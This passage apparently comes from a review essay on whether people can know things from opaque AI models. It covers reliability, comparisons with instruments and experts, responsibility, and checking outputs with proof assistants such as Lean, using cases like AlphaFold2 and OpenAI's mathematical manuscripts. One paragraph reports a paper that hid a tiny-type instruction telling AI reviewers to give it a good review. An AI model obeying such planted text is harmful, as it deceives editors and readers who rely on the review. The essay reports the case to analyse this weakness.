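| Conditions changed | Face recognition when people wore surgical masks | Suspend reliance until the old conditions return or developers adapt the program |
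| People relied on the wrong evidence | A network that supposedly recognised criminals by their faces, with about 95 per cent accuracy | Adopt better evidence when it becomes available, such as theories of what leads to crime |
| Nobody had considered something relevant | NarxCare, a system that wrongly flagged a woman for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were in her name | Let doctors and researchers debate the output and, if necessary, overrule earlier judgements |

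A reviewer pointed out to Durán that nobody could have rerun the Ariane launch. Durán replies that the failure is better treated as reliance on the wrong evidence. Most of his other proposals also begin after somebody has noticed that an output is wrong. NarxCare's record for other patients would not have alerted a doctor to the pets.

The advice to suspend reliance when conditions change is also hard to follow unless someone knows which conditions matter. Anyone can see that a mask will interfere with a program that measures the distances between a person's eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. The problem is much harder to spot in a classifier that Durán also mentions, which was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on whether there was snow in the picture. Its users could not have guessed from a good test score that a husky in snow was an unfamiliar case, so somebody had to find out what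 the program was responding to.

A reliabilist who wants to anticipate errors like this therefore needs some of the inspection that reliabilism was meant to make unnecessary. The inspection doesn't have to cover every step, because in the husky case one fact about the snow would have been enough. Durán accepts that his conditions probably don't cover every case. He is surely right that a standard under which any serious error disqualifies a program as reliable would require more certainty than any theory of knowledge can provide.

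### Instruments and experts

People also accept instrument readings and expert testimony without checking how they were produced. Duede argues that the grounds for trusting instruments and experts can't justify relying on deep learning.

A user can be justified in relying on an instrument that works through a physical process without having a theory of that process. In a Geiger counter, for example, radiation knocks an electron loose from a gas atom in a strong electric field, and this electron knocks others loose in a cascade that produces a detectable charge. A user can rely on the counter without knowing this. Galileo kept improving his telescopes when nobody could properly explain how lenses bend light, and alchemists tested acids with litmus centuries before chemists introduced pH. They did need good reason to believe that a dependable physical process connected the instrument to the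 world, and tests that showed the limits within which it worked.

Other tools, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure based on theory. With these tools, somebody does have to know the principles behind the procedure and when they apply. The program that simulates a pendulum in small time steps meets this condition, because a physicist can explain why the steps approximate the real motion and when they would be too long.

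According to Duede, a deep learning model fits neither description. It is a mathematical function, so no physical process links a melanoma to its output the way mercury's expansion links heat to a thermometer's reading. Its engineers know how to run it, and they know it multiplies and adds, but they don't know what principles its weights embody or where those principles stop applying.

Thermometers, like trained models, are trusted because they have been tested, and a model is often just as consistent, since it can produce the same answer for the same photograph every time. But test results generalize further for a thermometer. Someone who has checked one at 20 and 30 degrees can be confident about 25, because mercury expands smoothly. A photograph contains millions of values, and the toaster patch shows that changing some of them in one small area can completely change the model's answer.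 Duede's contrast still holds, but as a difference of degree that depends on the model and the task.

Duede's argument about experts starts with a physicist who accepts a theorem because a mathematician tells her it is true. She can't follow the proof herself, but the mathematician has a good reputation and other mathematicians have reviewed the work. These are good reasons only because somebody can check the proof. As the philosopher John Hardwig put it, the chain of appeals to authority "must end somewhere". Duede is willing to suppose that a model has reasons for its outputs, but nobody can evaluate those reasons, so a good reputation would not show that they were sound.

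Human experts are not transparent either. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that it is a double standard to demand more transparency from machines than any human decision-maker could achieve. Nobody can examine how a judge's brain produced a ruling, and the reasons she gives may not be the ones that moved her. Durán and Jongsma use this argument to defend doctors who rely on opaque algorithms. They add that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they could not fully explain.

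Koskinen thinks the comparison fails for science. A mathematician may first think of a theorem in a dream, but other mathematicians judge the proof she publishes, which does not have to resemble the dream. With an opaque model there may be no separate justification to publish, only a rough analysis of how the model behaved.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, thinks this view gives scientists too much credit, because their published reasons may also be rationalisations produced afterwards. Explanation programs can supply plausible rationalisations for a model too. But he recognises, as he did in a 2023 paper, that people can regulate what they do by the reasons they give. Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that she refused him because of a missed payment. She can then treat the next applicant with a missed payment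 the same way, and her manager can complain if she doesn't. Her explanation helps predict her later decisions even if it was not quite true of the first one. An explanation program that reports "missed payment" does not make the loan model treat later applicants the same way. Peters adds that developers can adjust the model, though they then have to check whether the adjustment worked.

Duede still finds the successes of deep learning too impressive to dismiss, and he does not conclude that scientists should stop using it. He thinks they need a new kind of grounds, and he is hopeful about experiments on the models themselves. In 2022 he complained that the available methods explained only how a model responds to particular inputs. The attribution graphs of 2025 are far more detailed, but each still covers only one answer to one prompt.

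### Science with models that nobody understands

Most research now depends on work that no single person could check. A biologist may publish a result that rests on a colleague's statistics, which she is not trained to assess. Koskinen argues that the biologist has to trust her colleague, not merely rely on him. A colleague who invents data betrays the biologist, whereas a rope that breaks only disappoints the climber who relied on it. On this view, which Koskinen says is widely accepted among philosophers who study science as a social activity, it makes sense to trust only people who can take responsibility for their actions.

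A scientist who doesn't understand an instrument, such as a microscope, can usually trust the people who designed it. But Koskinen argues that not even the developers of an opaque model understand how it reaches its results, so nobody can take full and informed responsibility for it. Scientists then depend on the model as they would on a colleague, although it can't take responsibility for its results.

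Koskinen considers whether a scientist and a model could together form a single responsible agent, roughly as Otto and his notebook form a single mind according to Clark and Chalmers. She finds this unpromising. Otto automatically accepts what is written in his notebook, whereas computer scientists keep testing opaque models because they don't automatically accept the outputs. A scientist may also stop paying attention to a familiar instrument, but if a colleague asks about it, she can explain it or find someone who can, neither of which is possible with an opaque model.

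Peters replies that "taking responsibility" has a weaker meaning that is enough for science. People must design, monitor and control a system so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures, but they need not understand everything relevant inside it. Similarly, the parents of a three-year-old often can't explain why he did something, but they are usually liable if he damages a neighbour's property. Peters also fears that Koskinen's demanding standard would let AI companies escape responsibility for products they chose to build. He points out that many scientific models, such as linear regressions and decision trees, are not opaque at all and sometimes predict as well as complicated ones.

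His point about companies is good, but the example of the child shows less than he needs. Parents who pay for a broken window have taken responsibility for their son without giving the neighbour any reason to believe what the boy says. Scientists want someone to take responsibility for a model partly so that they have a reason to believe its results. On Peters's weaker meaning, this reason comes entirely from the requirement that the system be reliable, and somebody has to establish that it is reliable.

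Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, argues that scientists have established this for AlphaFold2, a neural network developed by DeepMind. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters have not yet made public. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as the experimental results. It has since predicted more than 200 million structures, many times the number determined in the laboratory.

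According to Ortmann, scientists who use AlphaFold2 need compelling evidence that it is reliable for their purpose, and they need trustworthy researchers to have collected that evidence properly. Nobody has to understand everything the network learned in training. On this account, scientists must still trust other people, but those people are the testers rather than the designers. This is a good answer to Koskinen's claim that scientists have nobody to trust.

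It only partly answers another of her worries, that a tool can hide value judgements. A skin cancer program that misses few cancers may send many healthy people for surgery, and someone has to decide how many errors of one kind to accept in order to avoid the other. Testers can measure and report both kinds of error. A hospital can then take responsibility for accepting that balance, but only for the groups of patients the testers thought to examine separately.

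AlphaFold2 is also an unusually favourable case. Its task is well defined, experimenters had already determined a large number of structures, and CASP's organisers could keep the answers secret. Even so, scientists have tested only a small fraction of its predictions. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, observes that researchers largely take them at face value in further work such as drug discovery, where experiments come much later. Zakharova argues that the following claims can't all be true:

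- AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
- Predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless people could derive them from established scientific principles.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

Zakharova keeps the first two claims and gives up the third, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge can belong to science as a whole without being in any individual's mind. This would allow knowledge that no single scientist can trace to its grounds. But it seems to commit Zakharova to saying that AlphaFold's predictions follow from established principles, even though nobody can set out the derivation. A reliabilist could avoid this by giving up the second claim, since a prediction from a reliable source would then count as knowledge with or without a derivation.

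A model's success may also be an indirect reason to think that it contains something right. Many philosophers argue that the predictive success of science would be a miracle unless its theories were at least roughly true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, conclude that if this argument is sound for theories, a version of it is sound for systems such as AlphaFold2, which would then represent important aspects of proteins accurately. This argument should not be applied too quickly, because the classifier that relied on snow could do well on pictures like its training examples without representing anything about wolves. AlphaFold2's success with structures that were still secret is much better evidence, but biologists can't learn from it which aspects of proteins the network represents.

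### Knowing, understanding and answering for a decision

Durán and Jongsma discuss an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection. Suppose it correctly reports that a baby is at high risk. If other people have tested the algorithm well on similar babies, and the doctor has no reason to think this baby is an exception, it seems reasonable to say that she *knows* the baby is at high risk. She would say the same if the result came from a blood test whose chemistry she had forgotten. The argument from opacity is mistaken if it requires her, or anyone else, to follow the algorithm's steps.

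To *understand* why the baby is at risk, the doctor would need to grasp what makes infection likely in this baby and what would reduce the danger. A reliable prediction doesn't supply this. Similarly, AlphaFold2 can give biologists a protein's shape without explaining why the protein folds that way. Seeing how the algorithm works would help the doctor only if it used something connected with the causes of infection. If it used which nurse had filled in the chart, she would understand how it made the prediction but not why the baby was at risk.

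She also has to decide what to do, and she is answerable for that decision. Durán and Jongsma point out that some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could say they were putting safety first, and even a perfectly reliable prediction may not settle which is right. To answer for her choice, the doctor must be able to explain how she weighed the risk of infection against the side effects, and why she thought the prediction good enough to act on. Durán and Jongsma think she can do this without explaining the algorithm, provided she does not follow it blindly.

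They are probably right about the choice of treatment. But the parents may also ask why the algorithm picked out their baby, and if the doctor cites its success rate, she gives them the same answer she would give every family. If she can say nothing more specific, the parents can't point out that a particular reading was wrong or that she has overlooked something. The doctor may be able to know the risk from the algorithm's reliability alone, but she needs some view of what the prediction depended on to give the parents an answer they could challenge.

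A doctor rarely answers for such decisions alone, because hospital committees, auditors and, in the end, courts can also review them. Schliesser sees such institutions as ways of managing opacity. A ruler can't watch every official, so states built bureaucracies, which themselves became hard to see into and needed auditors. Courts settle disputed facts, such as who owns a house. He thinks judges have been so critical of the mistakes language models introduce into legal work because those mistakes weaken an institution that others rely on for checking.

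In a discussion below his essay, Schliesser accepts that relying on a language model is opaque in much the same way as relying on human experts. But he expects such models to make existing problems worse, because organisations will use them to replace steps that somebody could have followed. He also worries that failures will be harder to investigate. When an aeroplane crashes, investigators read its flight recorders and may reassemble the wreckage. If they can't rule out a possible cause, that alone can be reason enough to guard against it. When a language model is involved in a disaster, investigators may be able to show that its output contributed, but not what instructions or internal states produced it. Schliesser knows of no equivalent of a flight recorder for these models and doubts that anyone could build one at a reasonable cost.

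The Ariane inquiry could identify the number that had been too large, and engineers could then write a check for it. If the sepsis algorithm missed a sick baby, its developers could retrain it on more cases and confirm that it now gave the right answer for that baby. They still might not be able to tell which other babies it would miss for the same reason.

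## Checking the result instead of the process

Some answers, unlike a sepsis prediction, are easy to check. Suppose a chatbot gives 83 × 97 as the factorization of 8,051. Its user can work out that 80 × 97 is 7,760 and 3 × 97 is 291, and add them to get 8,051. She then knows that the factors are right, whether the chatbot guessed them, copied them from a table or derived them from 8,051 = 90² − 7². Her multiplication is a result check, a test of the output that does not depend on how the output was produced.

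Confirming the factors is much quicker than finding them. Someone who tries the primes in order has to get to 83, the twenty-third prime, before one of them divides 8,051. But not every answer about factors is so easy to confirm. If the chatbot correctly replies that 8,053 is prime, the user has no factors to multiply, so she has to divide 8,053 by each of the 24 primes up to 89 or look for a cleverer argument.

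### Suggesting a theorem and proving it

Scientists can use an opaque model in the same way if they treat its output as a suggestion. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, where people arrive at an idea, and the context of justification, where they establish that it is true. If scientists justify an idea without appealing to the network that suggested it, the network's opacity does not weaken their justification.

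His clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was connected to its signature, a whole number calculated by algebra, but they had no definite conjecture. A team trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so there was probably something to find. The team worked out which measurements affected the predictions most, combined them into a new quantity called the natural slope, and guessed a formula. They then constructed knots that broke the formula, revised it, and proved that for any hyperbolic knot *K*

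|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) · inj(*K*)⁻³.

Here σ is the signature, *c* is a fixed number, and vol and inj are two further geometric measurements. The theorem limits the difference between the slope and twice the signature. The network does not appear in the proof, so a reader who had never heard of it could check the proof.

Duede's other example, predicting where aftershocks follow an earthquake, is less clear-cut. The best theory had an AUC of 0.583, meaning that it had a 58.3% chance of scoring a place that had an aftershock above one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. A neural network reached 0.85, and researchers found that three measures of stress in the ground accounted for nearly all the variation in its forecasts. Duede argues that the theory improved with these measures is justified independently of the network, because it fits physical principles and predicts better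 than the old one. But the researchers chose the measures because they matched the network's forecasts, and there is no proof to check, so only earthquake data can show that the choice was good. In *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (2019), Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo reported that a model with two adjustable numbers did as well as the network.

Checking a result also can't show what a model failed to suggest. If the network had missed a simpler relationship between knots and their signatures, the proof of the theorem would be the same.

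### The four-colour theorem

The knot theorem's proof is short enough for people to read. In the four-colour theorem, the computer's work is part of the proof itself. Appel and Haken's argument of 1976 goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map.
2. It must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of more than 1,000.
3. Whichever arrangement it contains, one can replace that part with something smaller, colour the smaller map with four colours, and use the result to colour the original with four. So the original did not need five colours after all.

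People checked by hand that the list in step 2 was complete. A computer took more than 1,000 hours to check the arrangements in step 3.

Tymoczko set out his objection in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He imagined a genius called Simon among the mathematicians on Mars. After publishing many good proofs, Simon begins to announce results whose proofs are too long to write down, and the other Martians start to accept "Simon says" as a reason in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable. He concluded that mathematicians who accept the theorem rely partly on an experiment and that this changes what they mean by a proof, but he did not conclude that the theorem was doubtful.

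Tyler Burge disagrees in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He distinguishes a justification, which a person could give, from an entitlement, which is a right to rely on a source without being able to defend that reliance. A student is entitled to believe what her teacher tells her if she understands it and has no reason to doubt it. Burge extends this to computers, because intelligible output is normally a sign that it ultimately comes from rational people. Mathematicians use their eyes to read a computer's result, but they also use them to read an ordinary proof, without treating that proof as an experiment.

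His reply is persuasive for Appel and Haken's program, because they designed it to carry out a known procedure, but less so for a language model, which can produce intelligible references to papers that do not exist. Anyone who knows this has a reason for doubt, which removes the entitlement Burge describes.

Tymoczko may also have expected too much from human checking. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem that any mathematician could survey, but Percy Heawood didn't find the mistake in it until eleven years later. When Ulrich Schmidt examined part of Appel and Haken's proof for a thesis in 1981, he found a significant error in the part that people had checked by hand. Appel and Haken later repaired it.

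In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working partly with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal version of the whole proof. He used Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant, or program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. He started from a simpler 1997 proof that needed only 633 arrangements. He wrote procedures for checking the arrangements in Coq's own language, proved them correct, and then ran them in Coq.

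Nobody can check Gonthier's proof by hand either, but a mathematician who accepts it has to trust Coq rather than programs that two people wrote for a single theorem. Many other people use Coq for unrelated proofs, so they would have a chance to notice its faults. Pocket calculators deserve trust for much the same reason.

### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is another proof assistant, and most recent work with AI uses it. People, automatic search programs and language models can all write proofs for it. None of them needs to be reliable, because a small program called the kernel checks every proof.

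Suppose a proof concludes that 8,051 has a prime factor by citing the lemma that every whole number greater than 1 has one. The kernel accepts this step only if the proof also establishes that 8,051 is greater than 1. If any step is missing or invalid, the kernel rejects the whole proof, however plausible it looks to a reader.

Someone who relies on a proof that has passed still has to trust some things or check them herself:

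- **The kernel and the computer it runs on.** Programmers have written separate checkers for Lean, so she can run a second one.
- **The axioms.** Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof. It also has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets people leave a gap, and she should make sure that none remain.
- **The definitions and the statement of the theorem.** She has to read these and decide whether they mean what mathematicians mean.

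Even a perfect proof can be useless if the formal statement doesn't match the intended claim. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. Suppose someone formalizes it as "for every number *N*, there are primes *p* and *q* greater than *N* that differ by at most 2". This doesn't require *p* and *q* to be different, so anyone can satisfy it by choosing the same prime twice. It therefore requires only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. The mistake is easy to miss because "at most 2" would be correct if *p* and *q* had to be different, since two different primes greater than 2 can't differ by only 1. The proof checker's kernel would accept a short proof of the statement, and a careless reader would think that somebody had settled the twin prime conjecture.

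Proof assistants are so useful for checking opaque sources because reading a theorem's statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in some 13 million lines of code. Nobody will read those lines, but the theorem fits in a sentence, and experts concluded that the formalization worked. A formalized textbook has many more definitions and statements to compare with the original, and Meta's attempt in May to formalize 26 mathematics textbooks was full of errors.

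### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the resulting papers into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that many of the proofs came with a Lean version and that more would follow.

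Reports differ on how many of the results had a formal proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the repository's own figure of about 42 per cent of the main results, while Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third of the results. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that OpenAI published about half without full verification. These figures may count different things, but by any of them, a large part of the collection had no formal proof.

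The model failed on most of its 4,000 problems, but this doesn't weaken the formalized results. The hospital in the previous section had to worry that its skin program was merely the luckiest of 20 candidates. A formal proof can't pass by luck, so one that passes after 3,999 failures is as good as one that passes on the first attempt. The failures do matter for the unformalized manuscripts, because selecting proofs that look convincing may also select mistakes that do. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model could not solve.

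The first mistakes became known within a day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the wrong sign, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

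Checking the rest by hand will take a long time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee writes that a senior colleague could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, and the reply described it as "a serious hallucination". That verdict also came from an opaque model, so somebody would have to check it too.

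A formal proof may not show that the accompanying paper is correct. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a written paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they did not match. For instance, one lemma in OpenAI's paper estimates the size of a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker.

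Their simplest example explains how this can happen. Let

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1.

The polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. ChatGPT was given a bad proof of this, which factorized *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and was asked to write the same argument in Lean. The factorization is wrong, since at *x* = 0 it gives −1 while *p*(0) is 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A user who saw only that the Lean proof had passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

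Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, believes the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. So mathematicians have good reason to believe the theorem, but the argument they can most easily read is not the one the kernel checked. Someone who wants to know *why* solutions to the equations can break down still has to work through the paper.

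Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, because the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This rules out a machine that translates all of mathematics faithfully, but an expert can still compare a single theorem with its formal statement.

Formal proof can't establish that a result is new or important either. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gave a Lean proof for each of its ten results. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

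Formalization is starting to take much less effort, though. By November, Anthropic's researchers could repeat their work on Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, first announced in 2013 and since grown to more than 500 pages, was formally verified on 10 November. A start-up called Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem whose proof no single person had fully understood, and reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. If the effort required keeps falling, OpenAI or others could formalize many of the remaining manuscripts without waiting for human referees.

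Checking the result only works if the proof is available. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. The company has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be sure it is correct before they release it. Until they do, other mathematicians can't check it themselves.

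### Asking for something people can inspect

Few users have a proof assistant for their questions, but they can often ask a model for a result they can inspect. Suppose a clerk needs to know which years are leap years. If she asks a chatbot about each year separately, she gets a list of answers but no rule to check. If she asks for a program, it may treat every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. This is correct for every year from 2001 to 2099, so a few tests would probably not reveal the error. But the rule is a single line, and a colleague who knows the calendar can see at once that it fails for 2100, which is divisible by 100 but not by 400. Once they correct it, they can use the program without the chatbot.

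A program like this is as open as Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, and a mistake can survive in it just as easily if nobody checks. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for a January 2026 report. Although 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, only 48 per cent said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar has an interest in such a result, and self-reported habits are not very reliable, but developers have little reason to understate their care.

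References are easier to check than code, because anyone can look up whether a paper exists. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz and his colleagues, published as a letter to *The Lancet*. These are the proportions of papers that cited at least one paper that did not exist:

| Year of publication | Papers with a fabricated reference |
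|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| 2026 (first seven weeks) | 1 in 277 |

The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread, though the audit can't prove that AI produced any particular reference. It does show that in thousands of cases no author, reviewer or editor did a check that takes a minute. It doesn't measure how often authors check, since an author who checked nothing may still have had correct references. The editors of an education journal made the same mistake in their own editorial, where at least nine of the 31 references were wrong or did not exist. The publisher retracted the editorial in November.

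Checking that a reference exists is also not enough, because it may not support the claim. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had instead found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. The papers were real, and reading them properly would have prevented the mistake.

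Some people now have another model do the checking, which creates a new weakness. Retraction Watch reports that one research paper contained an instruction, in tiny type that matched the colour of a graph, for any AI reviewer to give it a good review. A human reader would hardly have noticed it, and a reviewer who pasted the paper into a chatbot might have received a favourable report without knowing why.

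### Answers that are slow or impossible to check

Suppose a model gives a cancer patient a 70 per cent chance of surviving for five years. She can't check this in any way that would help her choose a treatment. Even after five years, her own outcome will be very weak evidence about the forecast, because a 70 per cent chance of surviving is compatible with dying. Her hospital would have to follow many patients with the same forecast and see whether about 70 in every 100 survived, and by then treatments may have changed. The resulting record would measure the model's reliability, with the usual limits of such records, but it wouldn't verify the forecast she received.

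Acting on a prediction can also make it impossible to check. If the sepsis algorithm flags a baby, the doctor gives antibiotics, and the baby stays well, nobody can tell whether the drugs prevented an infection or the warning was false. Researchers could learn more by comparing many babies whose doctors saw the warnings with many whose doctors did not. Such a trial would need careful design, and it still would not show what would have happened to this baby without the antibiotics.

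The results of a policy are often harder to check, because a government can't observe the same economy both with and without it. A minister who asks a model whether cutting public spending will increase growth may be able to test a small measure in a few towns first, but not a national budget. Her staff can still ask the model for its sources and calculations, confirm that the papers exist, and check the arithmetic. Any of these checks might expose a serious mistake, but a report can pass all of them and still depend on a forecast that nobody can test before the minister has to decide.

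## Fluent use, trust and catching errors

The minister's staff can check the sources and arithmetic in an AI-written report, but they may not think to do so if they have used the tool smoothly for so long that they no longer notice it. Interface designers have often aimed for this transparency-in-use. Wheeler argues in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines* that they should aim for something else with some AI tools.

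One of his examples is the iCart, a supermarket trolley with a display in its handle that showed which of three health categories a product belonged to. It changed what shoppers bought. Wheeler imagines a later version in which a trained model assigns the categories and a colour code shows them. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who use a tool skilfully, without anything going wrong, stop noticing it.
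2. People can't easily check something they don't notice.
3. Deep learning networks sometimes classify things in ways that no person would.
4. So a skilled user may act on one of these odd classifications without realising that she would have disagreed with it.

A shopper might buy a few unhealthy snacks that she believes are good for her. Wheeler accepts that this example isn't alarming, but people also use these networks to help diagnose diseases and drive cars. In earlier work he therefore advised designers to keep such tools noticeable.

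Wheeler regards it as an open question whether an AI tool could drop out of its user's attention as a hammer does, and his warning doesn't depend on settling it. One reason for doubt is that an AI tool does something more like reasoning. Wheeler replies that people's brains classify and infer all day without their noticing, and that a hammer disappears from attention even though it is outside the body.

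Wheeler's evidence for odd classifications comes from a 2013 study by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. They started with a network that could distinguish pictures of cars from other pictures, then altered a few of the car pictures so slightly that people saw no difference. The network no longer classified them as cars. Designers can add altered pictures to the training data, but he expects that the network would still misclassify other pictures.

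Keeping a tool noticeable does not let its user inspect its reasoning, and Wheeler admits that designers might be unable to display a deep network's reasons. A flashing light on the trolley can at most remind the shopper to compare the category with her own opinion of the biscuits. This checks only the result, and it helps only if she has an opinion.

### Looking for a middle course

Interruptions can be useful. Wheeler describes an experiment by Reicherts and Rogers with Tableau, a program that turns data into charts with a few clicks. Inexperienced users can easily produce a chart that suits the data badly. The researchers added an assistant, secretly operated by a person, that asked users about their choice of chart and guided them. They concluded that this kind of conversation suits unfamiliar or open-ended problems, while an ordinary interface suits people who know what they are looking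 for.

Wheeler later proposed designing AI tools to work like road signs. A driver looking for Edinburgh Castle notices the sign that points right and takes the turning without interrupting her driving. If she thought the castle was to the left, she can notice the conflict and think about it.

Wheeler finds a practical model in another supermarket device. Kalnikaitė, Bird and Rogers designed a scanner that clips onto a trolley and displays a row of lights. The number of lights shows how far a product has travelled, and their colour shows whether it is organic. A small face shows how the shopper's choices compare with other people's. Shoppers found the device easy to use and said it did not disturb their shopping, though it slowed them down. When the face was neutral or unhappy, they scanned more alternatives. Wheeler takes the slower pace as a sign that shoppers could assess the information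 the device gave them.

But the shoppers were assessing the products, looking for a jar of honey that had travelled less far. The results don't show that they would have noticed a wrong distance. To find out, the researchers would have had to plant some wrong distances and count how many the shoppers questioned. The device is a good example of a tool that people notice without being interrupted, but it is not yet evidence that such tools help people catch a machine's mistakes.

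### Noticing a fault without watching for it

In *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, Naeem and Hauser (2024) think that people can use an AI tool fluently and still notice when it goes wrong. They imagine EarSpeak, a wearable device that names the objects in front of its wearer through an earpiece. Saira, who is blind, has used it for a year. She no longer pays attention to the voice and is simply aware of a door ahead.

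Amna bought an early version of EarSpeak that failed to announce doors, and she kept walking into them. She had to pay constant attention to the device, so she never came to use it fluently. Naeem and Hauser think that many unreliable tools are like this, because people keep noticing their faults and stay careful. In a second version of the story, Amna couldn't return the device and learned to rely on what it announced but ignore its silences. Eventually she did this without thinking, and her *way of using* the device was then reliable even though the device was not.

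Rare faults are harder to catch. Suppose Saira's device starts to miss one table in every hundred. If she passes five tables a day, it will miss one about every three weeks, which is too seldom for her to learn a pattern. But if the device is silent while she is standing in her own kitchen, where she knows there is a table, she may realise at once that something is wrong, even if she wasn't monitoring the device. Similarly, someone who glimpses a lion in a dark city street dismisses it immediately, even if they hadn't been thinking about their eyesight.

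Naeem and Hauser call this sensitivity epistemic integration. A person has integrated a way of forming beliefs if it is reliable and she is in a position to notice if it stops being reliable. They describe two ways to achieve this. One is to learn why the tool is reliable. If Saira is a computer engineer who has studied EarSpeak's code and training data, she knows when to expect errors. The other is to use the tool for a long time, so that the beliefs it gives her become connected with many others. She then notices a fault because the new beliefs conflict with those she already holds, even if she doesn't know how the device works.

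It may be impossible to learn why a deep network is reliable. Naeem and Hauser suggest that users can partly make up for this with expert advice and a record of past successes. Long use is a slower way to learn whether a tool is reliable, and it also seems to depend on how quickly users discover mistakes. If EarSpeak misses a table, Saira finds out within seconds, when she bumps into it. Someone who has asked a chatbot about history every day for two years may never have found out which answers were wrong, so her experience may have taught her only that it is pleasant to use.

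Much therefore depends on what the user already believes. Philosophers call a reason for giving up a belief a *defeater*, and Naeem and Hauser use two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false. For example, if a surgical program suggests cutting an important vein, a cardiologist knows from her training that this must be wrong. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the source is unreliable, such as a flickering calculator display.

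People have fewer defeaters, or reasons to reject a claim, outside their own field. Naeem and Hauser imagine that Faiza asks a chatbot how deep-sea creatures get their energy. She would reject the answer that they get it directly from sunlight, because she knows that the deep sea is dark, but she would probably believe that they eat certain rocks.

Their proposals for designers and governments follow from this:

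- Tools should indicate how confident they are in each result.
- A tool that malfunctions should fail conspicuously, for instance by shutting down, even if it could still offer its best guess.
- Experts should be the ones to use expert systems, so training experts remains as important as before.
- Companies should disclose their algorithms and training data, and more people should learn how AI systems fail.
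- Tools that make many subtle errors should stay noticeable during use.

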